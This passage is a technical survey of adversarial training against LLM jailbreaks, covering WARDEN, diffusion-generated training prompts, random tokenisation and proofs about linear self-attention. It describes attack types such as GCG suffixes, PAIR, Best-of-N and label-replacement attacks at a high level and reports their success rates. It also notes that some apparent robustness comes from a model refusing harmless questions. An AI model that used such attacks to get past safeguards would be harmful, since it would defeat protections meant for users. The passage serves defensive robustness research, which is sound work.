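Adversarial training protects against one kind of change in the distribution of inputs. If an adversary may move each training example by at most r, the distributions it can reach form an ∞-Wasserstein ball. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the worst average loss over this ball equals the average of the worst losses within distance r of each example. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao and Chen, 2017) finds that, for many losses, robustness over Wasserstein balls approaches a gradient penalty as the balls shrink. The geometric and distributional descriptions of adversarial training therefore lead to the same penalty on slope.

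Zhang and colleagues add a second adversary, which changes how much each training prompt counts. Their method, WARDEN, computes CAT's perturbations as usual and then minimises

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P_n)\le\rho} \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\mathcal L_\theta] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P_n)\Big\}$$

Here $P_n$ gives every harmful training prompt equal weight, Q is the adversary's weighting, and $\mathcal L_\theta$ is the loss on a perturbed prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as Q moves away from equal weights. The constants ρ and κ limit how uneven Q can become.

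Zhang and colleagues prove that the inner maximum equals

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \tau\log \mathbb{E}_{P_n}\big[e^{\mathcal L_\theta/\tau}\big]\Big\}, \qquad \tau=\lambda+\kappa$$

so an algorithm has to search over only one number, λ, instead of all possible weightings. The resulting weights are proportional to $e^{\mathcal L_\theta/\tau}$. If two prompts have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 10. When τ is large, the logarithmic term is close to the mean loss plus the variance of the losses divided by 2τ, which is 2.05 for these two prompts at τ = 10. WARDEN therefore mainly discourages uneven losses across the training set.

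That theorem concerns how to compute the objective. It has no implications for prompts outside the training set, because the divergence is infinite for any Q that puts weight on a new prompt. Zhang and colleagues use experiments to support the claim that reweighting improves robustness, and they caution that reweighting does not guarantee protection against substantially different attacks.

On Mistral-7B, WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate from CAT's 10% to 5.62% with a learned λ, and to 5.75% when the algorithm recomputed λ at every step. The tests used only 40 harmful requests for each of four attack types. Most of the improvement came from one attack, GCG, whose success rate fell from 32.5% (13 requests) to 17.5% (7 requests).

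The gains were larger for CAPO, whose rate fell from 44.12% to 20.63% on the same model. With λ fixed at 5 instead, the rate was about 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN cut CAPO's rate from 22.62% to 12.13%, but the score on simple harmless questions fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so some of the apparent robustness probably comes from the model refusing too much.

### Generating the missing prompts

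Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) change which prompts the model trains on in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They point out that a model may refuse an elaborate attack string but comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. Such prompts are ordinary language missing from the training set, and shifting the embeddings of existing prompts does not produce them.

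Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates new prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a sequence. They fix a harmful answer y, have the diffusion model write prompts x that could precede it, and apply CAT to those prompts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y,\,y_{\text{refusal}})\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

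The last term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary prompts. The theorem behind the method compares $R_{\text{diff}}$, the average worst-case loss over the diffusion model's prompts, with $R_{\text{pop}}$, the same average over the real distribution of prompts that lead to harmful answers. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2Mt$$

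where t is the total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts, averaged over harmful answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions assign to any set of prompts. The proof uses the standard fact that the averages of a function between −M and M under two distributions differ by at most 2M times that distance.

Hu and colleagues assume that t is small but do not measure it. For distributions over whole sentences, t can easily be close to 1, and at t = 1 the bound is 2M, which holds for any two distributions. The theorem also concerns an average over all the diffusion model's prompts, but in training Hu and colleagues generate 1,000 prompts per harmful behaviour and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful answers from the target model. They also remove CAT's loss thresholds, so nothing in training keeps the loss within fixed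 limits. Finally, $R_{\text{pop}}$ is an average over naturally occurring prompts, while an attacker looks for a single prompt that works, however unnatural.

The experiments are more informative. These are attack success rates on 100 harmful behaviours for Llama3-8B:

| Training | Inpainting | Best-of-N | GCG | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 98% | 99% | 39% | 100% |
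| CAT | 88% | 0% | 4% | 88% |
| MixAT | 77% | 2% | 4% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without vector shifts | 23% | 88% | 20% | 88% |
| DAT | 32% | 0% | 8% | 36% |

DAT's advantage over CAT comes almost entirely from the inpainting attack, whose prompts are generated with the same diffusion technique as DAT's training data. The test behaviours came from a different benchmark, so DAT did not simply memorise them, but we would expect it to do best on this kind of text. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one of the five attacks succeeded 18% of the time with DAT and 93% of the time with CAT.

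The last two rows give the most useful comparison for understanding why CAT works. Best-of-N had an 88% success rate against the model trained with varied prompts alone, and adding vector shifts reduced it to zero. The shifts therefore protect against something that better coverage of ordinary language does not. The theorem does not explain this, because it treats the worst-case loss around each prompt as given.

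The slope penalty does not fully explain the gain in robustness either. Hu and colleagues set the perturbation radius to 10 million for both CAT and DAT, so only the number of attack steps limits the shifts. If each step has length 0.1, as in Fu and Wang's update rule, 20 steps can cover a distance of 2, which is 40 times the radius in Fu and Wang's experiments. An approximation for small ε may not hold over such distances. A ball of radius 10 million contains the embeddings of every prompt of the same length, but 20 gradient steps explore only one path through it, so training this way does not guarantee robustness to all those prompts.

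Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of inpainting attacks from 54% to 22%. Hu and colleagues interpret this as evidence for their theorem. However, when they trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the success rate was 61%, at equal compliance with harmless requests. That is higher than the 54% with one effective prompt. The results fit the theory that training needs difficult prompts at least as well as the theory that it needs representative ones.

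### Training on random tokenisations

The same text can also reach a model as different sequences of vectors, because a tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows more than one way to split a word. A tokenizer might turn "revolution" into one token, for example, but the word could also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models on randomly chosen splits. This exposes a model to many embedding sequences with the same meaning, and unlike CAT's shifted vectors, they all consist of real tokens.

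They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. With standard tokenisation, its accuracy was 94%, and a search for damaging splits reduced it to 6.1%. After training on random splits, the same search left accuracy at 69.6%. Training methods that could produce a wider range of splits held up better against a broader search, while sampling more evenly from the same range made no significant difference. This looks more like containment than smoothing, because the attacker chooses from the kinds of splits that training covers. None of these tests involved jailbreaks.

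Steger and colleagues also derive a Lipschitz bound for a one-layer transformer f. If two token sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ in at most k positions, then

$$\lVert f(s_1)-f(s_2)\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert W^E\rVert \left(\frac{d}{d-1}\right)^{2} C_1C_2\,\sqrt{k}$$

Here $\lVert W^E\rVert$ is the most that the embedding matrix can stretch a vector, d is the number of dimensions in an embedding, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the sizes of the other weight matrices. Two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt2$ apart, so k replacements change the input by at most $\sqrt{2k}$. The embedding matrix and each later layer can enlarge that change by at most a fixed factor. In the toy vocabulary $\lVert W^E\rVert$ is also $\sqrt2$, so the embedding part of the bound allows one swap to move a word's vector by as much as 2, though no two words are more than 1.79 apart.

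The bound applies to replacements at fixed positions, so it does not cover the splits used in training, which add tokens. The proof includes the prompt length in $C_1$, but the theorem statement omits it, so the guarantee is weaker for long prompts than the formula implies.

Training affects the formula only through the sizes of the weight matrices, and Steger and colleagues do not prove that training on random splits makes those matrices smaller. They do find that, after such training, different splits of the same word produce more similar internal vectors, which suggests a smoother model. A full explanation would have to derive the change in the weights from the training procedure. Fu and Wang do this for a much simpler model, in which perturbing the embeddings produces a ridge penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the squared size of the weights.

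## Proofs in a small model that learns from examples in its prompt

Fu and Wang's proof extends earlier results about a one-layer transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. The model is simple enough that researchers can write down its weights after training and calculate how an attack changes its answers. Adversarial training makes this model less sensitive to altered inputs by shrinking the weights it applies to its examples, sometimes so far that its answers approach zero.

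### Linear regression inside a prompt

In-context learning means making a prediction from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) studied it with simple functions instead of language. Each prompt contains N example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, whose label the model has to predict. Every label equals w·x, where w is a hidden vector of task weights. The inputs and w are random Gaussian vectors with d coordinates. Because w differs from prompt to prompt, the model has to infer it from the examples. The best possible method for this problem is least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function to data.

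Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out exactly what one layer of linear self-attention learns from such prompts. The layer takes the prompt as a matrix E, with one column per example and the query in the last column, and computes

$$E=\begin{pmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_N & x_q\\ y_1 & \cdots & y_N & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(E) = E + W^{V}E\,\frac{E^\top W^{KQ}E}{N}$$

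The product $E^\top W^{KQ}E$ contains a score for every pair of columns, and the layer adds up the columns of $W^V E$, weighted by those scores. Linear self-attention omits the softmax that an ordinary transformer uses to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The prediction is the bottom-right entry of $f(E)$, the position of the query's missing label in $E$.

Training starts from weights of a special form:

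$$W^{V}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&\sigma\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{KQ}=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma\,\Theta\Theta^\top&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here σ is a small positive number and $\Theta\Theta^\top$ is a d-by-d matrix scaled to size 1. From this start, the entries that would complicate the prediction are zero at the end of training, which leaves

$$\hat y = x_q^\top A\,\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Big)$$

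where A is the corner entry of $W^V$ times the top-left block of $W^{KQ}$. Those two factors start at the same size and stay balanced during training. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett use this balance to prove that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and they leave other starting points as an open question. They also replace ordinary training with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over infinitely many tasks.

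If the inputs have covariance matrix Λ, gradient flow ends at $A=\Gamma^{-1}$, where

$$\Gamma = \Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I$$

and tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances of the coordinates. In plain words, the trained model multiplies each example's input by its label and averages the results. It corrects that average with a fixed matrix to get an estimate of w, and takes the dot product of the estimate with the query. This amounts to one step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from zero. Least squares would compute the correction afresh from each prompt, whereas this model learns it once, so its predictions go wrong when the inputs in a new prompt have a different covariance.

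With 40 examples whose inputs have one coordinate and variance 1, Γ is 1.05. If the hidden weight is 2 and the examples' squared inputs average exactly 1, the average of $y_i x_i$ is 2. For a query of 1, the model predicts 2/1.05 = 1.90, slightly below the correct answer of 2.

### Replacing one example

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can make this model output any number by replacing a single example. The attacker can draw the new input at random and choose only its label, or fix any nonzero label and choose only the input. Either attack works at every stage of training.

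In the one-coordinate case, suppose one of the 40 examples has input 1 and label 2, and the attacker changes the label to 4,122. The average of $y_i x_i$ rises from 2 to 105, and the prediction becomes 100. The attack works because the model adds up the examples' contributions and cannot discard an outlier. Least squares has the same weakness. No other fixed matrix A would help unless it made the prediction zero. Any useful guarantee for this model therefore has to limit how far the attacker can move an example.

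Anwar and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training helps, using eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on the same regression task. For each training prompt, they used five gradient steps to find harmful changes to a few of the 40 examples. Models trained against three altered examples became much more robust to attacks that altered seven, especially when the attacker could change the inputs. Adversarial training worked about as well when added after ordinary training as when used from the start. Deeper models were not consistently more robust.

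These results are experimental, and Anwar and colleagues do not prove that adversarial training helps the linear model. They also found that attacks calculated for the linear model increased the GPT-2-style models' errors but did not make them produce the attacker's chosen output. The larger models therefore probably do not compute the same single gradient step, even on the task the theory describes.

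### An attack on a suffix of examples

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, limit the attacker and then prove a result about adversarial training. They start with N ordinary examples and append M more with correct labels. The attacker may shift the input of each appended example by a vector $\delta_i$ of length at most ε, but cannot change the labels, the original examples or the query. The robust risk is the expected error under the worst such attack:

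$$R(\theta, M)=\mathbb{E}\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\tfrac12\,(\hat y-y)^2$$

The appended examples stand in for an adversarial suffix in a jailbreak prompt, and the limit ε reflects the finite vocabulary from which each suffix token comes. One-hot vectors are √2 apart, so a ball of that radius around one token contains every possible replacement. Fu and colleagues let ε grow in proportion to √d for their main result. When every coordinate has variance 1, √d is the typical length of an input, so the attacker can make a change comparable in size to the input itself. CAT's usual shifts are much smaller relative to the embeddings.

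The worst-case loss is hard to analyse directly, so Fu and colleagues minimise a surrogate loss, an easier quantity that is never smaller than the true training loss. They use the same initialisation and gradient flow as Zhang, Frei and Bartlett. If every training prompt has an adversarial suffix of length M, training ends at

$$A=\big(\Gamma(M)\,\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi(M)\,I\big)^{-1}\Lambda,\qquad \psi(M)=\frac{M^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2}$$

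where Γ(M) is the earlier Γ with N + M in place of N. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary solution. Otherwise, adversarial training adds a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, as a ridge penalty would. The learned matrix shrinks, and the prediction becomes less sensitive to every example in the prompt.

### Why a short suffix in training limits the effect of a long one

The attacker can choose the shifts so that all M altered examples move the prediction in the same direction. If M is small compared with N, the total change in the prediction is then proportional to M times the size of A, and the squared error it causes is proportional to the square of that product.

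Training balances this error against accuracy on the task. Once the attack term dominates, the best A shrinks in proportion to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$, where $M_{\text{train}}$ is the suffix length in training. An attack with a suffix of length $M_{\text{test}}$ therefore causes a squared error proportional to $M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$. The bound that Fu and colleagues prove has the same form:

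$$R \;\le\; O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The last term equals $N^2(\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}})^4$, so it stays constant if the length of the training suffix grows in proportion to the square root of the length of the test suffix. For example, doubling the training suffix is enough to keep the same bound against a test suffix four times as long. The result assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt and that the variance of the inputs is bounded.

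A constant bound can still be a high one. Consider 20 coordinates with variance 1, 100 original examples, ε² = 20 and an attack on 100 appended examples. The full theorem, of which the expression above is a simplified form, gives these values:

| Suffix length in training | Upper bound on robust risk | Average prediction on an unaltered prompt, as a share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 2,802 | 83% |
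| 10 | 240 | 22% |
| 100 | 40 | 1% |

Training on 10 altered examples removes most of the bound, and training on 100 lowers it to a sixth of its value at 10. However, the last column shows that the model trained on 100 altered examples barely uses its prompt.

A model that always outputs zero would have a robust risk of 10 here, because no attack could affect it. The bound is always at least four times this model's error. So the theorem explains how sensitivity to the attack falls as the training suffix gets longer, but it cannot show that the trained model is both robust and useful.

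### Suffixes of tokens in five language models

Fu and colleagues then tested the prediction on Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests followed by adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, generated with the GCG attack. They then ran five suffix attacks on 100 harmful requests, with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. In every setting, training with 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30%, including against 120-token suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

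When the test attack was also GCG, the success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. The pattern was less reliable for the other four attacks, and on Llama-3-8B none of them showed a significant correlation. Fu and colleagues explain that, for two of the attacks, training had already reduced the success rate to almost zero in most cases, which left little variation to measure and accounts for some of the missing correlations.

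The correlations support the idea that longer training suffixes improve robustness and longer attacks reduce it. They are weak evidence for the square root specifically, because other ratios that rise with the test length and fall with the training length, such as $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, would probably also correlate with the success rate.

Training with longer suffixes also did not work better against every kind of attack. PAIR, which does not use a suffix, succeeded on 84% of requests to the original Vicuna-7B, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training with 50-token suffixes.

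The theorem uses shifted vectors as attacks in both training and testing, and the experiments on language models use text suffixes in both. The work therefore addresses attacks longer than those in training, which containment arguments could not cover, but it does not explain why training on shifted vectors protects against altered text. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix to the model to study that question.

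### Altering the query instead of the examples

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, study attacks that alter the query but not the examples. They ask whether a model trained against such attacks on some tasks will be robust on new ones. Each task is to classify inputs as 1 or −1. In each training task, one coordinate of the input always equals the label, and the others agree with it only weakly, with sizes between 0 and a small number λ. This strong coordinate is a robust feature because a small change cannot reverse its sign, and the weak coordinates are non-robust features. The strong coordinate differs from task to task, so no fixed set of weights is robust on all of them.

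Kumano and colleagues calculate the best weights for one layer of linear self-attention, with every weight restricted to between 0 and 1. After ordinary training, the model adds up all the query's coordinates with equal weight. If there are enough weak coordinates, an attacker can reverse the sign of the total by shifting each one slightly. After adversarial training with one particular attack size, the model gives more weight to coordinates that have large values in the examples. A feature of size α then contributes in proportion to α² instead of α, which favours robust features.

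Suppose that on new tasks the robust features have size α, the non-robust features have size β, and the attacker shifts each coordinate by about β. Ignoring constant factors, the ordinary model becomes vulnerable when there are more than α/β non-robust features for each robust one, while the adversarially trained model withstands up to (α/β)² non-robust features for each robust one. If α is 20 times β, these limits are 20 and 400.

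The analysis assumes that features fall into clearly separate groups and that few useful features are strongly anti-correlated with the rest. In real images, the usefulness of features varies gradually. The model still did well on handwritten digits (MNIST), where adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 72% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy under attack rose only from 21% to 34%.

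If the attack used in training is strong enough, the best weights are all zero and the model gives no answer. A robust classifier does exist for these tasks. It finds the query's largest coordinate and returns that coordinate's sign, but one layer of linear self-attention cannot implement this rule.

Additional layers remove some of these limits. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers two classes of Gaussian inputs whose mean and covariance, μ and Σ, are the same in every task apart from a random rotation. The best robust classifier for a task weights the coordinates, before the rotation, by

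$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attack and increases with its strength. As in the result of Fu and colleagues, protection takes the form of a ridge term.

Kumano proves that an adversarially trained model with enough layers approaches the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach, as the numbers of training tasks and examples grow. It needs at most as many layers as there are distinct variances among the directions that separate the classes. If there are at least two such variances, ordinary training stays a fixed amount above that error, even with unlimited data. The proof assumes that training finds the best weights, which Kumano shows for gradient flow only in a two-layer case where one matrix is trained.

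Six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention showed a similar benefit on image classes not seen in training. On the Caltech-256 dataset, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 78.0% to 74.6%.

### Does a larger model tolerate more?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that robustness grows with a model's size. Their attacker changes the distribution of the hidden task weights w, not individual examples or queries. If the new distribution is within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the expected one, their bound on the expected error is

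$$R_\rho \;\le\; R_0 + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac dm} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

where $R_0$ is the error without a shift, m is the dimension of each attention head, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. From this they conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows as √m and that the number of extra examples needed to offset a shift grows as ρ².

The proof assumes the dependence on m instead of deriving it. Its lemma on how strongly predictions respond to the task weights contains no m, and the factor √(d/m) enters later as a scaling assumption. The proof also assumes that the trained model performs ridge regression, which requires inverting a matrix computed from each prompt. But according to Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, one layer of linear self-attention applies the same fixed matrix to every prompt.

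Experiments on real language models give mixed support. Zhang, Zhang and Liu gave Qwen2.5 models eight labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, flipped some of the labels, and measured the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. That share was 0.44 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 for 1.5 billion and 0.59 for 3 billion, but 0.47 for 7 billion. Two of these values exceed 0.5, the largest share in their description of the test. The three largest models have the same head dimension, so the bound predicts no difference between them. *Bigger Is Safer* attributes the 3-billion-parameter model's advantage to its having more layers, which the one-layer theorem does not cover.

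## The proof that embedding perturbations lower a bound on error under attack

Fu and Wang prove that training a small attention model against shifts to its embeddings lowers an upper bound on its error, even if the attacker later alters the raw inputs instead. As in the earlier proofs, training shrinks the attention weights, which limits the effect of changes much larger than any used in training.

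### An attack on each side of the embedding matrix

The task is the same as in the earlier proofs: the prompt contains N examples of a linear rule, and one layer of linear self-attention has to predict the label of a query. Fu and Wang add a trainable matrix $W^E$, which multiplies every input before the attention layer:

$$\mathcal{E}(Z)=\begin{pmatrix} W^E x_1 & \cdots & W^E x_N & W^E x_q\\ y_1&\cdots&y_N&0\end{pmatrix}$$

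The raw inputs have $d_0$ coordinates and the embeddings have d. The labels bypass the embedding matrix.

During training, the attacker adds a vector $\delta_i^E$ of length at most ε to each embedded example, which becomes $W^E x_i+\delta_i^E$. It can perturb all N examples, but not the labels or the query. At test time, the attacker instead perturbs the last M examples before they are embedded, adding a vector $\delta_i^O$ of length at most ρ to each raw input, so the embeddings become $W^E(x_i+\delta_i^O)$. The robust risk is again half the expected squared error, now under the worst test-time attack.

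Each part of this model stands for something in CAT:

| Language model trained with CAT | Small model |
|---|---|
| One-hot vector of a token | Raw input $x_i$ |
| Column of the embedding matrix | Embedded input $W^E x_i$ |
| Shifts to embeddings that make a harmful answer more likely | Shifts to embeddings that increase the prediction error |
| Jailbreak suffix made of tokens | Shifts to the raw inputs of the last M examples |

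Fu and colleagues compare the labels to the next tokens that a language model learns to predict. But each token in a language model is both an input and the label for the position before it, whereas the small model has separate inputs and labels.

In the toy vocabulary, replacing "tea" with "coffee" changes the raw input by a distance of √2 and moves the embedding by 0.63, far beyond a training radius of 0.05. The proof has to show that training within that radius still helps against such replacements.

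### Four terms that limit the training loss

We can write the model's prediction as an average over the examples:

$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\,s_i$$

The score $s_i$ measures how strongly example i matches the query, and $p_i$ is what the example contributes to the answer. They depend on the attention weights as follows:

$$p_i = c\,y_i + u\cdot W^E x_i,\qquad s_i = q\cdot W^E x_i + y_i\,(r\cdot W^E x_q),\qquad q = Q\,W^E x_q$$

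Here c is the corner entry of $W^V$ and u is the rest of its bottom row. Q is the top-left block of $W^{KQ}$, and r is the part of the bottom row beneath that block. (If u is not zero, the query's own column adds one more term, which the attack does not affect.)

Shifting an embedding by $\delta_i$ changes both factors, so the product becomes

$$(p_i+u\cdot\delta_i)(s_i+q\cdot\delta_i)=p_is_i+(u\cdot\delta_i)\,s_i+p_i\,(q\cdot\delta_i)+(u\cdot\delta_i)(q\cdot\delta_i)$$

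The attacker chooses all the shifts together to make the total error as large as possible, and the result has no convenient formula. Fu and Wang therefore bound each part separately. The square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares, and the half in the definition of the error turns the four into a two. This gives a surrogate loss with four terms:

| Term | What it limits | Formula |
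|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | The error without an attack | $2\,\mathbb{E}(\hat y-y_q)^2$ |
| $\ell_2$ | The effect of changed contributions | $\frac{2\epsilon^2}{N}\lVert u\rVert_2^2\;\mathbb{E}\sum_i s_i^2$ |
| $\ell_3$ | The effect of changed scores | $\frac{2\epsilon^2}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_i p_i^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\lVert q\rVert_2^2$ |
| $\ell_4$ | The effect of changing both at once | $2\epsilon^4\lVert u\rVert_2^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert q\rVert_2^2$ |

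The third term shows how the attacker's maximum disappears from the formulas. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $p_i(q\cdot\delta_i)$ is at most

$$\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (q\cdot\delta_i)^2}\;\le\;\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\;\sqrt N\,\epsilon\,\lVert q\rVert_2$$

because no shift is longer than ε. Squaring this, doubling it and averaging over prompts gives $\ell_3$. The other two attack terms follow in the same way.

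As before, training that brings the surrogate down also lowers a ceiling on the true loss.

### How the attack becomes a ridge penalty

Training starts from the same special weights as in the earlier proofs, with u and r set to zero. Fu and Wang show that u and r stay zero under gradient flow.

The gradient of $\ell_1$ with respect to u or r is an average of products that each contain an odd number of coordinates of the hidden task vector w. Since w and −w are equally likely, these products cancel. The gradient of $\ell_3$ with respect to u is zero for the same reason, and $\ell_3$ does not depend on r. The other two terms, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_4$, contain $\lVert u\rVert_2^2$, which is zero and has zero gradient when u is zero. Therefore u and r stay at zero throughout training, and so do $\ell_2$ and $\ell_4$.

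When u is zero, the model's answer is just a weighted sum of the labels. An attacker who shifts an example's embedding can affect the answer only by changing the weight on that example's label.

That leaves $\ell_1$ and $\ell_3$. Each contribution is now $p_i=c\,y_i$, and the average squared label is tr(Λ), where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Let $B=c\,Q\,W^E$ be the matrix that converts a query into the vector that scores the examples. The third term becomes

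$$\ell_3 = 2\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Bx_q\rVert_2^2 = 2\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\;\mathrm{tr}(B\Lambda B^\top)$$

If the input coordinates are independent with variance 1, this is $2\epsilon^2 d_0$ times the sum of the squared entries of B, which is a ridge penalty with strength proportional to ε². The problem no longer involves an attack and is now ordinary training with a penalty that favors small B.

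The penalty has this form because the attacker can change an example's score by at most ε times the length of q. The attention weights can reduce the attacker's influence only by making q shorter.

The link between adversarial training and ridge regression also exists outside transformers. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study an ordinary linear model that predicts y as x·β. If an attacker can move x by up to δ, the worst squared error is exactly

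$$\big(|y-x\cdot\beta|+\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_2\big)^2=(y-x\cdot\beta)^2+2\delta\,|y-x\cdot\beta|\,\lVert\beta\rVert_2+\delta^2\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$$

The last term is a ridge penalty, but the middle term is not, because it depends on the current error as well as on β. Fu and Wang get a pure ridge penalty because the surrogate loss replaces the square of a sum with separate squares, which removes cross-terms like this one.

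The middle term can make adversarial training behave differently from ridge regression. Suppose every input is 1 and every label is 2. Ridge regression with penalty strength λ gives β = 2/(1 + λ), which shrinks steadily as λ grows. Exact adversarial training leaves β at 2 for any radius below 1 and sets it to zero for any radius above 1, where the attacker can reverse the sign of the input. The two methods behave more alike on real data, which are noisier. On records of 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the coefficients followed very similar paths as the penalty or the radius increased, except that adversarial training reached exactly zero at a finite radius.

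### The weights after training

The two remaining terms form a quadratic function of B, so Fu and Wang can find its minimum by completing the square. Their Theorem 1 gives the resulting prediction:

$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i\Big)^{\!\top}\! A\,x_q,\qquad A=(W^E)^\top\Big(W^E\,\Gamma\Lambda\,(W^E)^\top+\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\,I\Big)^{-1}W^E\Lambda$$

where Γ is the same matrix as in the earlier proofs, $(1+\frac1N)\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I$.

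The prediction has the same form as in the earlier proofs except for the matrix A. When ε is zero and $W^E$ is invertible, the embedding matrix cancels out and A equals $\Gamma^{-1}$, the solution that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found for ordinary training. A positive ε adds the ridge term, which makes A smaller.

Fu and colleagues had found almost the same formula for training on $M$ appended examples, but with $\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ multiplied by $M^2/(N+M)^2$, the square of the share of examples that the attacker could alter. In the new training problem, the attacker can alter every example, so the share is 1.

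The ridge term in Kumano's best robust classifier involves no surrogate loss. Its size, τ, follows from the equation

$$\tau\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\big\rVert_2=\text{the attacker's radius}$$

The ridge form is therefore exactly right for at least one related problem.

To see what the shrinkage does, suppose the input coordinates are independent with variance 1. Then Γ is the identity matrix times $\gamma=1+(d_0+1)/N$. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ be the singular values of $W^E$, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. Along the i-th of these directions, A multiplies by

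$$a_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\gamma\,\sigma_i^2+d_0\,\epsilon^2}$$

This number is also the share of the correct answer that the model recovers along that direction, on average over prompts. When ε is zero, the share is 1/γ in every direction that $W^E$ preserves. As ε increases, the share falls in all of these directions, and it falls fastest in those with small singular values. The embedding matrix barely stretches those directions, so an attacker with a fixed radius in embedding space can more easily overwhelm the signal along them.

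The embedding matrix of the toy vocabulary has singular values √2 and 1, and it maps a third input direction to zero. With 40 examples, γ is 1.1:

| Training radius ε | Share recovered where σ = √2 | Share recovered where σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 54% |

The same shrinkage limits the attack at test time. With the labels fixed, the prediction is linear in each example's input, so a shift ten times as long changes the prediction ten times as much. Making A smaller reduces the effect of long and short shifts in the same proportion. Training with small shifts can therefore help against a much larger ρ, even though the training ball does not contain the altered inputs. Shrinking A also makes the model lose some of the correct answer, because the examples' useful information passes through the same matrix.

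### From the trained weights to a bound under attack

Theorem 2 concerns the attack on raw inputs. If the embedding dimension d is at most $d_0$, then

$$R_{\rho,M}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\,\sum_{i=1}^d\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

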